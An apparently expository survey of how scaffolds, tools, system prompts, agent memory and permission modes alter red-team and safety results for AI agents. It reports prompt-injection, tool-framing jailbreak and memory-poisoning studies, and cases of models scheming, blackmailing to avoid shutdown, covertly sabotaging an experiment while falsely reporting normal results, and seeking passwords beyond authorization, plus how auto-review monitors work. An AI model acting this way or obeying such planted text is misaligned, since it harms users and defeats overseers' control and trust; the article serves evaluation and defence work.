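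In some studies, one scaffold does consistently outperform the others. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write game logic, Claude Code had the highest solve rate with every model in the scaffold comparison.

### When a swap changes a great deal

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules an agent must work out by playing. ARC Prize, the organization behind it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in the Standard scaffold and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Those scores used different reasoning-effort settings, but the gap remains when the settings match. At maximum effort the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and at low effort they were 17.5% and 98.0%.

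Between moves, the Standard scaffold keeps the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations.

OpenAI had already identified this problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and compacting the conversation raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in a scaffold that favours its own model, but ARC Prize's measurements of Astra are consistent with this result.

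ARC Prize uses the Standard scaffold to compare models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its provider's own features. Comparing scores across the two scaffolds exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% on that scaffold.

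Lewis's experiment with Yuj shows how a scaffold's effect can depend on the space available. The table shows how many of the same 169 tasks Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved.

| Context window | Full conversation | Shortened results and stall handling |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

Three other models also improved in the smallest window, solving 9 to 31 more tasks. Lewis ran each version only once per task, but chance is unlikely to explain the first row, where 34 tasks changed from failure to success and only 5 changed the other way. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from shortening old results and how much from the response to stalls.

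Shortening the history can also hurt performance. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), context compression cut the tokens sent to two models by 54% and 77% but lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points. Compression may have removed requirements or debugging details that the models needed later.

Liu and Han also found a few large effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger task set. In 34 of its runs, the model's response was cut off at the output limit, and all but one of those runs failed. Claude Code asks the model to continue when this happens, but OpenCode did not. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146. This supports the view that the cutoffs helped cause the gap, but the increase was not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent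 by 14 points, for reasons that remain unclear.

A scaffold is therefore likely to matter most when attacks take many steps, the context window is small or the model's tool calls need translation. Evaluators can often check the logs for these conditions. If an attacker averages one turn in one scaffold and 14 in another, or if many runs end with a full context window, a low ASR is weak evidence that the model resisted.

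### Scaffold swaps in safety tests

Programming and puzzle scores can't show how a scaffold affects safety, since an agent may remain just as capable in a new scaffold but break different rules. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested the effect of scaffolds on safety in a simulated bank whose rules paraphrase EU law. Four open-weight models handled 156 customer cases in each of five scaffolds. The customers were ordinary or impatient, and none were attackers, so the test measures something close to the agents' propensity to break rules. A program scored the actions the agents took and the messages they sent.

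Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across scaffolds. For qwen3.8-flash-next, it ranged from 82.1% when the model had to search for the bank's rules to 93.6% when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions. The model ranked last of the four models in the search scaffold and first in the review scaffold. The share for deepseek-v4.1-flash varied by only 1.9 points. These differences between models are suggestive but not firmly established (p = 0.07), and Huyut did not rerun identical cases to measure chance variation.

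With the search scaffold, agents broke a rule in 17.1% of cases where the search returned no relevant section of the manual, compared with 10.3% where it returned one. Some of these violations may be due more to the search tool than to the model's unwillingness to follow rules.

One problem lay in the model's own abilities, and none of the scaffolds solved it. Customers had 14 days to withdraw from a credit agreement, and the agents often miscounted the days. In all five scaffolds, they handled between 67% and 71% of these cases correctly. The reviewer didn't help, perhaps because it was the same model and made the same mistake.

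Tests of coding agents also suggest that the effect depends on the pairing of model and scaffold. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark, weaker models often caused harm in every scaffold, while stronger models were more likely to cause harm in one scaffold and avoid it in another on the same task. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) found that the same model could detect an attack in one coding product and miss it in another, and that a different attack could reverse the result. A red team that tried only one of those attacks would have recommended the product that missed the other.

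## Toolsets, system prompts and instructions about autonomy

After choosing a scaffold, a tester decides which tools to give the agent and what instructions to put in its system prompt. Either decision can change a model's refusal rate by tens of percentage points, even when the harmful request stays the same.

A tool can affect a finding by making a harmful act possible, bringing third-party text into the model's input, making a harmful request look like routine work, or indicating what the operator (whoever deploys the agent and writes its system prompt) expects.

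### New actions and untrusted text

An agent without a payment tool can't make a forbidden payment, even if the model would make one given the tool. Similarly, an agent may fail a hacking test because it has no command shell.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, the rules of a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get around the cap. When Llama had a transfer tool, it broke or tried to break the rules in 63% of the baseline requests and 85% of the requests that described the payment as an internal adjustment.

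Without the tool, the same prompts produced no forbidden transfers because the models had no means of moving money. The advice the models wrote in that condition is a fairer baseline. Llama never recommended breaking the rules in text, so having the tool seems to have changed its behavior. The results for Mistral are less clear. On requests involving arithmetic, it broke the rules in 18% of its text answers and 57% of its runs with tools, but on emergency requests the rate was 18% in both.

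A tool that reads web pages, files or messages also exposes the agent to indirect prompt injection. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) planted instructions in the tool results of a ReAct agent. The attack succeeded in 60% of runs when the instructions claimed authority and 25% when their wording was neutral, against a baseline of 0%. With only 20 runs per wording, the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance (p = 0.054), but the gap between 60% and the baseline is unlikely to be.

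A read-only tool can expose an agent to a planted instruction, but the agent usually needs another tool to act on it. Adding an email tool to an agent that browses the web can therefore produce a finding that neither tool would produce alone, if the permission settings allow the agent to send the email.

### One intent, two wordings

Tools also change how a request looks. The purpose is obvious in a request to reject job applicants over 50, but the same request carried out through a series of calls that search, filter and update applicant records might look like ordinary office work.

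*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* (ICML 2026) measures how tool framing affects refusals, using 1,040 matched pairs of prompts in 13 categories of harm. The prompts in each pair express the same harmful intent, one as a direct request and the other through tool invocations. In conditions that primed the models to act as agents, the tool version lowered refusal rates from 85.2% to 45.0% for GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

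The effect depended heavily on the type of harm. Models complied with more than half of the tool-framed requests for harms such as fraud and discrimination, but still refused most requests for hate speech. This is probably because fraud can be broken into steps that have innocent uses, whereas the text of hate speech is hateful whichever tool sends it. A red team that tested only hate speech could conclude that tool framing hardly matters.

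A language model checked whether the paired prompts matched in meaning and judged that they did for 98.9% of the expanded set. But prompts with the same intent can differ in how plainly they reveal it, so some of the drop may come from models failing to recognize the harm, which would still benefit an attacker. The refusal rates don't measure how often an agent would have completed the harmful task.

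### When the tools are merely visible

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on harmful requests from the AgentHarm benchmark, keeping the wording of each request fixed while changing the surrounding context. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused as the researchers added an agent-style system prompt, then visible tools with an instruction to answer in prose, and finally an instruction to call the tools.

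| Model | Text only | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, answer in prose | Told to call tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 82.6 | 79.4 |
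| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 78.0 |

The agent-style prompt had little effect by itself, but refusals fell in all eight models once the tools were visible. The system prompt in that condition still told the model to make tool calls, which conflicted with the instruction to answer in prose. With that line removed, refusals remained 6.4 to 38.9 points lower than with text only.

This seems to contradict the 2024 browser-agent study, in which adding dummy tools left refusals about as strong as in chat. The choice of tools may explain the difference. Rodríguez and colleagues provided the specific functions needed for each harmful request, so the model's tool list included a way to do what the user wanted.

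The grading method may also account for part of the drop. A language model judged the text answers, while in the tool conditions a program checked for calls to the harmful functions.

The researchers then looked inside the models to see whether tools made them less able to detect harm. A signal learned from the models' internal activity in chat still separated harmful from harmless requests when tools were present. It scored between 0.76 and 0.91, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But tools changed how strong the signal had to be before the model refused. The gap between chat and tools was largest for the requests that registered as least harmful, so a test with only extreme requests would probably understate the effect of tools.

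Refusals in the tool setting were also easier to overturn. The researchers took requests that a model refused in both settings and ran an attack that optimizes added text step by step. Within 40 steps, the attack overturned all of Llama-3.1-70B's refusals and 20% of Gemma-4-12B's in the tool setting, but none of either model's in chat.

Rodríguez and colleagues couldn't tell where in training the difference arises. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence about Anthropic's models. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of the company's harmlessness training environments were chats without tool calls. Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to these environments substantially reduced misbehavior in agent tests, even though the tools were useless for the requests. This suggests that the good behavior Claude 4 had learned in chat only partly generalized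 to settings with tools.

Models sometimes describe what they infer from a tool's presence. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reproduces a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified a jailbreak and decided not to help. The model then reasoned that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and requested four production passwords and keys. It apparently treated the tool as a sign that somebody else would check the request, though written reasoning may not reveal the true cause of an action.

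### Three endings for one system prompt

Cartagena and Teixeira's main experiment tested how much the system prompt affects such behavior. Six models received harmful requests, mostly worded as jailbreaks, in simulated workplaces such as a law firm and a drug company. The basic system prompt told the model to use its tools to help the user. A second version also told it to verify that each action was authorized before calling a tool, and a third told it to call tools "proactively" and use all of them.

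The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call.

| Model | Basic prompt | Check authorization | Use tools proactively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

A few sentences in the prompt changed GPT-5.2's result by 57 points and Claude's by 21. GPT-5.2 scored 73% with the authorization prompt, and Claude scored 74% with the proactive one. When both models had the basic prompt, their scores were 49 points apart.

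DeepSeek's improvement under the proactive prompt probably doesn't reflect better judgment, because the share of its runs with no tool calls rose from 7% to 35%. The researchers couldn't explain this rise.

Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs under the basic prompt, and Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of its lead to avoiding tools. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe only 11% to 24% of the time. That comparison is stricter than it seems, because any call to a data tool counted as forbidden in four of the six workplaces, so making no call was often correct.

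Someone reading only the agent's final message would have missed many of the failures. With the proactive prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs, but it had also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them.

### Goals, pressure and hints in SchemeArena

The experiments so far concern harmful requests. System prompts can also affect an agent's tendencies, including its tendency to scheme, or covertly pursue a goal that conflicts with its assigned task. *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (2026) separated the inclination to scheme from the ability to, but only in a handful of scenarios.

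*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 400 scenarios and varied four factors in each: a long-term goal, pressure such as a threat of replacement, hints about how to pursue the goal, and monitoring. The agents had harmless short-term tasks and tools from 28 categories of real services, and GPT-4o generated the tools' outputs. The paper tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, o1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all more than a year old.

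With every factor switched off, the judge found scheming in 22% to 32% of runs, depending on the model. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points. Adding a long-term goal raised the rate much more, to 81% for Qwen3-8B, 79% for Qwen3-32B, 76% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74% for o1.

Hints affected the models differently. A light hint brought both Qwen models to about 99%, while o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints to exceed 96%. Claude reached only 69% even with detailed hints, which was lower than its rate when given a goal and no hint.

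Telling the agents that someone was monitoring their actions but not their reasoning raised scheming by about 5 points in the three closed models. If the runs were independent, chance could produce a gap of that size between two sets of 400 runs, so the result is weak evidence that monitoring increases scheming.

The researchers' selection of scenarios probably inflates the main results. They kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it when given a goal and a light hint, and three of those models were also in the final test. This raises the overall rates of scheming. It also favors scenarios in which a goal leads to scheming, so it may exaggerate the effect of a goal.

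The judge may also be unreliable. On a sample of runs that people had labelled, it had 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision and 100% recall. This combination is possible only if the judge labelled every run in the sample as scheming, including the roughly 17% that people considered innocent. The check therefore provides no evidence that the judge can recognise an innocent run, and the scheming rates of 22% to 32% found with no goal, pressure or hint could include many false alarms.

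### From blackmail to sabotage

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) drew wide attention to tests that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In its scenarios, models from several companies blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov and colleagues later found that, in a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to behavior it had learned from fiction about AIs.

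The Next Web (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 has passed the original test with a score of zero. These scores call for some caution because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

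In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory whose next experiment would remove a model's ability to report on itself. The system prompt described the agent as the team's informal technical lead, and the message history showed that the project lead had overruled its objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. In one run, it replaced a key file with zeros and reported that everything had gone normally.

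The other 11 models hid an intervention in only one of 220 runs, but open interference was common. In 13 of 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they refined the scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model with a low rate might fail just as often in a version tailored to it. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test, but it covertly sabotaged the work at similar rates with and without such a remark.

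### Is the prompt to blame?

When a few sentences can produce or remove a behavior, one view is that the finding is an artifact of the prompt because the tester wrote the bad behavior into the instructions. The opposing view is that operators write such instructions too, so sensitivity to them is a hazard.

SchemeArena's sample prompt supports the first view. It gives a bank's security agent the long-term goal of establishing persistent access and ensuring its continued deployment, and tells it that its thoughts are unmonitored and where to install a monitoring hook. An agent that acts on this prompt is largely following its operator's instructions, and few banks would give an agent such instructions.

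Cartagena and Teixeira's results are harder to dismiss because an instruction to use tools proactively could appear in almost any commercial product. Claude Code's auto mode similarly encourages the model to keep working.

Many test prompts fall between these extremes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked for an employer that seemed to be hiding a safety risk. Its instructions were to "do the right thing, even when it's hard", which a company might plausibly write. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison recreated a benchmark whose prompt instructed an agent with an email tool to "act boldly" and stated that nobody would monitor its outputs. The instruction to act boldly is easier to imagine in a real product than the statement about monitoring.

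Scoring errors can also make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. Prism's developers, who built the tool to automate research on evaluations, describe small prompt changes that led GPT-4.1 to blackmail indirectly, for example by asking an ally to do it. The original scorer counted only threats sent directly to the victim, so the measured blackmail rate could fall while the model continued to arrange blackmail.

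The most useful missing fact is how often real deployments combine the wording with the tools that the harmful act requires. If a share s of deployments uses the risky combination, the overall rate is

overall rate = s × (rate with the combination) + (1 − s) × (rate without it)

Suppose 1% of deployments use a particular configuration, and the agent misbehaves in 75% of those sessions and never elsewhere. The overall rate is 0.75%, or 7,500 sessions per million. A typical customer could reasonably ignore the finding, but the model's provider could not. Providers could estimate the share of deployments that use the configuration from the system prompts and tool lists their customers send.

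Testers can reword the critical sentence in the prompt in several ordinary ways to see whether the behavior persists, since a behavior that depends on one exact phrase will rarely occur by accident. They can also ask operators what they meant. If an operator intended the harmful act, the finding concerns misuse, and a better-worded prompt won't prevent it.

Real incidents could also provide evidence. Lynch and colleagues describe how an agent running in OpenClaw published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. That agent's full instructions and tool list would show whether ordinary wording had been enough to prompt the attack.

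*AutoHoney* places opportunities for covert misbehavior in production codebases, whereas existing tests mostly use artificial settings. Running the operator's actual prompt in those codebases, with and without the suspect sentence, would show whether the effect persists outside a scenario written to provoke it.

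## Memory across sessions

An agent takes standing instructions from the notes it carries between sessions as well as from its system prompt, and an attacker can try to plant instructions in those notes. In this attack, called memory poisoning, the agent reads planted text once and saves something from it. The saved note can redirect the agent in a later session where the original page or email no longer appears, whereas an ordinary prompt injection requires the planted text to be in the model's input when the harm happens. A test that ends with the first session would miss the later harm.

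### Four stages and one product

A poisoned note has to get through four stages. First, the agent, or a separate program that manages its memory, has to save something from the planted text. Many systems then compress what they save into a summary or a list of facts, and the attacker's meaning has to survive the compression. In a later session, the system has to retrieve the note, and the model has to act on it.

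Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured these stages separately. They count a note as saved only if it keeps the attacker's meaning, so their first rate covers both saving and compression. The chance that an attack works from start to finish is then

success rate = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(acted on, if saved and retrieved)

One part of the test uses 200 planted notes meant to change an agent's actions. The agent first reads a document containing a planted note while doing an ordinary task. In a later session, half the tasks are close to the note's subject and half are unrelated to it. The table shows the rates for Kimi K2.6 when a separate program manages its memory.

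| Stage | Task close to the note | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|
| Saved | 65% | 65% |
| Retrieved, if saved | 95% | 18% |
| Acted on, if retrieved | 82% | 12% |
| Product | 51% | 1.4% |

The same notes are about 36 times as likely to work when the later task is closely related to their subject, so a red team that tested them only on unrelated tasks would find almost nothing.

Changing the retrieval method may affect the success rate more on unrelated tasks than on close ones. Some systems use semantic search, which always returns the few notes closest in meaning to the request, however weak the match. In Kimi's tests, it retrieved 99% of the notes even for unrelated tasks. If the model acted on them as often as before, the success rate on unrelated tasks would rise from 1.4% to 7.7%, while the rate on close tasks would rise only from 51% to 53%, so testers who used only close tasks would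 see little difference between the two methods.

These products are approximations, because the formula is exact only when each rate is measured on the cases that passed the previous stage. Pulipaka and colleagues measured the last rate with the note already in the model's input, including in cases where the memory manager would have left it out. When they linked the stages case by case, success on unrelated tasks reached 5.0% for one model, although multiplying the separate rates gives at most about 2% for any of the six models. The memory manager probably selects the notes that fit the task best, and the model is more likely to act on those.

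Splitting the result into stages also shows where a model is strong. With the same memory manager, the system saved only 5.5% of the notes when the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, but once a note was in its input, Sonnet acted on it in 60% of close tasks. A test that put notes directly into memory would score Sonnet at 60% and Kimi at 82%, whereas the rates across all stages are about 3% and 51%.

### Saving and compressing

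The save rate depends partly on whether the model or the separate manager does the saving. When Kimi controlled its own memory tool, it saved 81% of the action notes, compared with 65% under the manager. For notes about the user's preferences and beliefs, Sonnet's rate was 64.2% with its own tool and 13.6% with the manager. Under a manager, planted content usually gets saved only if the model repeats it in its answer and the manager then classifies it as worth keeping.

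The way a scaffold presents documents and memory tools also affects how often a model saves planted notes. GPT-5.5 saved almost all of them in a setup modeled on OpenAI's, but fewer in setups modeled on Anthropic's and Google's. Sonnet remained fairly resistant to the action notes even in the more permissive setups, so some of its resistance may come from training.

The system prompt can change the rate even more. Automatically optimized warnings against saving content from documents cut Kimi's save rate for preference notes from 95.0% to 6.2%. An attack adapted to those warnings raised it to 64.6%, so a tester who tried only the original attack would have greatly overestimated the defense.

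Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They had picked attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result shows that successful attacks carry over to the products, but not how often a new attack would succeed.

Summarizing interactions can remove an attack before it reaches memory. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added a step that summarized each interaction before saving it. The share of planted instructions that reached memory fell from 100% to 63.9% for both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 97.2% to 61.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every instruction that survived the summary still worked.

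### Hermes and OpenClaw

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge et al., 2026) compares two agent products, Hermes and OpenClaw, both running GPT-OSS-120B with their default prompts and memory settings. The benchmark has 3,240 cases in six classes of attack. An attack counts as successful if the planted instruction ends up in memory, whether or not the agent acts on it. The average attack success rate was 66.67% for Hermes and 34.25% for OpenClaw.

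In each table cell, the first figure is the share of cases in which the agent saved the instruction, and the second is the share of those saved instructions that influenced a later session.

| Class of attack | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Open instruction to remember something | 18.3% / 44.2% | 42.7% / 86.3% |
| Instruction that a routine user reply sets off | 67.9% / 13.8% | 76.0% / 92.8% |
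| Claim repeated so that it survives compaction | 45.1% / 11.3% | 85.2% / 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% / 5.9% | 64.5% / 42.1% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% / 11.7% | 73.3% / 35.5% |
| Harmful step in a learned procedure | Not applicable | 58.3% / 61.7% |

OpenClaw doesn't turn finished tasks into reusable procedures, so its average covers only five classes. On those five, the average for Hermes is 68.3%.

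The headline figures understate the difference between the products because they measure only whether an attack is saved to memory, not whether it affects a later session. Multiplying the two rates within each class and averaging over the five shared classes gives about 44% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. The products therefore differ eightfold in attacks that affect what the agent does later, compared with twofold in saving.

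Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to three features of Hermes. Its instructions about what to remember are more permissive, which helps attacks that look like ordinary facts. It also compacts its memory when it reaches 2,200 characters. Planted text can easily reach that limit, and the summary tends to keep whatever the text repeats. Hermes also puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw looks up its notes only when the model calls a search tool.

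These explanations fit the numbers, especially the large difference in how often saved notes take effect. But the comparison is between whole products, so it can't show how much each feature contributes. Both ran on a single model, and some cases supplied the planted text as a labeled block of outside data, whereas a deployed agent would have fetched it with a tool.

The description of OpenClaw also needs to specify a version and configuration. Pulipaka and colleagues list it among the products that load every saved memory into the model's input, which is closer to how Dash and colleagues describe Hermes. The two teams may have looked at different versions or settings. If OpenClaw loads every memory, P(retrieved) is 1, and its low rate of later influence might not hold.

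The ranking of memory designs can depend on the attack. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested five designs with four smaller models, planting text through email and calendar invitations. On average, the agents saved the text in 98% of runs and acted on it in 60%. ExpeL had the lowest rates of acting on poisoned notes, between 28% and 63% depending on the model. This is perhaps because it stores past attempts as examples, and the model treats those as less authoritative than facts. But against a standard prompt injection, ExpeL was the worst of the five, at 92%, while most of the others almost always resisted.

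### The same note in different models

To show that memory caused a result, testers need runs that differ only in what the memory contains. Xu and colleagues compared agents with no added memory, a harmless memory and a malicious memory. They gave each agent a safe and a risky version of the same tool, and the system prompt favored the safe one. The conversation history was empty, so only saved memory could carry the attacker's preference into the task.

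The three models chose the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of trials with a malicious memory and never without one. Malicious memories that told the agent to perform steps in an unsafe order worked less often, in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials. The harmless-memory condition shows that merely retrieving a note does not confuse the agent.

The near-100% result comes from conditions that favored the attacker. Almost every instruction reached memory, and the prompt included a line ranking stored preferences above the agent's default guidelines. Removing that line lowered the rate only to 94.4% for two of the models. A larger scaffold change, which stored developer rules and user preferences separately and gave the rules priority in the prompt, cut Claude's rate from 97.2% to 2.8% with tools from LangChain. With tools from LlamaIndex, another agent framework, Claude's rate fell only from 100% to 58.3%,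 and Gemini's stayed at 100%. Testing this defense on one model in one framework would have been a poor guide to how well it worked in the others.

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) found a much wider spread among models in commercial coding agents. They ran two Claude models in Claude Code and two GPT models in Codex, with harmful instructions already in the agents' memory files. Each cell gives the share of ten trials in which the attack worked in the first session.

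| Model | Expose a private key | Install a vulnerable package | Promote a credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Ten trials are enough to distinguish a rate of 0% from 100%, but not 80% from 60%. When Gadgil and colleagues repeated the first session as part of a longer experiment, Haiku's rate for the private key went from 80% to 60%, and Opus's rate for the package went from 90% to 70%. A result of 0% also doesn't establish that the true rate is close to zero, because an agent with a true failure rate of 26% would complete ten trials without a failure about one time in 20.

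GPT-5.2 scored zero for the vulnerable package because it didn't run the installation itself. It treated the instruction as legitimate rather than refusing it. In one case, it copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that Codex loads automatically in every session, and told the user to install the package.

The researchers put the instructions into the files themselves, so these rates don't account for how likely an attacker is to get instructions saved there. Their early attempts to use outside content to make the agents rewrite their own memory files didn't easily succeed, so the end-to-end risk by that route may be low. But people also copy ready-made instruction files from public repositories, and they can save an attacker's instructions that way.

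In a second session, Haiku's rate for exposing the key rose from 60% to 100%, apparently because the code it had written in the first session served as a precedent. Its rate for installing the package fell from 80% to 10% because the package was already there, so the drop is not evidence of resistance.

An agent can refuse to follow a note and still leave it in memory. Opus never exposed the key in either session, but the harmful instruction was still in the file at the end of all ten runs. If the user later switched to a cheaper model, it would read the same instruction. GPT-5.2 exposed the key in some first sessions but had deleted the instruction by the end of every run. Gadgil and colleagues therefore report a separate persistence rate, the share of runs that end with the planted text still in memory.

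### Long sessions without an attacker

A long session could also change an agent's behavior without an attack. Compacting the context or shortening old tool results can remove an early instruction or warning. Haiku's second session also suggests that an agent copying its own earlier code could repeat a careless shortcut as readily as a planted one.

The control runs of Xu and colleagues provide a little evidence against a general drift. Agents with no memory or a harmless one stayed at 0% both in the tests of long series of interactions and in a test that kept the whole conversation in one session. But these agents had ordinary tasks and a clear instruction to prefer the safe tool, so the runs are little evidence of how agents handle harmful requests or whether they take unauthorized shortcuts under pressure. In the 2024 browser-agent study, a long web page weakened refusals in only one model,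 but the page was far shorter than the text current agents can process.

A direct test would give the agent the same harmful request, or the same chance to exceed its authority, at the start of a session and again after hours of harmless work. A third condition could put unrelated text of equal length before the request, to separate the effect of length from the effect of the work. Any approvals should come from a script, because a person's attention may also decline over a session.

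### Starting from an empty memory

Most red teams prefer to start every run with an empty memory, which makes sense because earlier attacks can change the results of later ones. Opus installed the vulnerable package in 70% of runs when that attack came first, but in none when the private-key attack came before it, perhaps because the private-key attack had made the model more suspicious. Clearing the memory keeps each run independent and limits the test to what the agent does within one session.

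A test that starts with empty memory can still measure the save rate, the first factor in the formula, if the testers inspect the memory when the run ends. Existing harmless notes made little difference to the save rate in most of the combinations that Pulipaka and colleagues tested. The one large exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate manager, where the save rate for preference notes, averaged over two attacks, was 19.0% without existing notes and 39.0% with them.

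If testers wipe the memory after each run, they can't measure the later factors. P(retrieved) is zero, and so is the measured success of any attack that depends on a later session. Hermes and OpenClaw would both score 0% because of the procedure. The testers also can't see how an agent treats a returning user, whose saved preferences may conflict with a new request.

Torres and colleagues avoided both problems by letting each agent build up a memory from a simulated working week, then saving a copy and restoring it before every attack scenario. Each scenario therefore began from the same realistic state, and they used a follow-up request to check whether the planted note took effect.

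## Permission modes and human approval

An instruction planted in a web page or a saved note does harm only when the agent acts on it, and the permission mode determines what happens to that action. Changing only the permission mode can therefore change the attack success rate (ASR) that a red team measures. How much it changes depends on which actions go to a human or automatic reviewer and how often the reviewer catches the dangerous ones.

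### What reaches a reviewer

Claude Code's Manual, auto and bypass modes have close counterparts in Codex, which offers approval by the user, Auto-review by a second model, and Full Access.

By default, Codex lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox and asks the user only when an action has to cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven.

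The table compares the two automatic reviewers, based on Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Read-only actions and most edits in the project folder | Anything the sandbox already allows |
| Goes to the reviewer | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and other edits | Requests to leave the sandbox, and outside tools whose settings require approval |
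| Reviewer's input | User messages, most tool calls and CLAUDE.md, but no tool results | Messages, tool calls and tool results, but no hidden reasoning |
| Repeated blocks | Manual prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

Anthropic's classifier doesn't see tool results, so planted text in a file can't mislead it directly, but it also lacks facts such as who owns the job the agent is about to cancel. Codex's reviewer has those facts but is exposed to the planted text. Claude Code adds a separate filter that scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious content, so an injection has to get past the filter, the agent's model and the classifier.

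A test record that lists only "auto mode" doesn't show which model the classifier used. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The default is now Sonnet 5, and recent versions let users choose another model.

Changing the mode can also change which of the user's rules apply. Many users pre-approve every command that starts with `python`, which allows almost anything to run. Manual mode runs those commands without a prompt, while Auto mode ignores such broad rules and sends the commands to the classifier. Manual mode can therefore be less supervised than Auto mode under the same settings.

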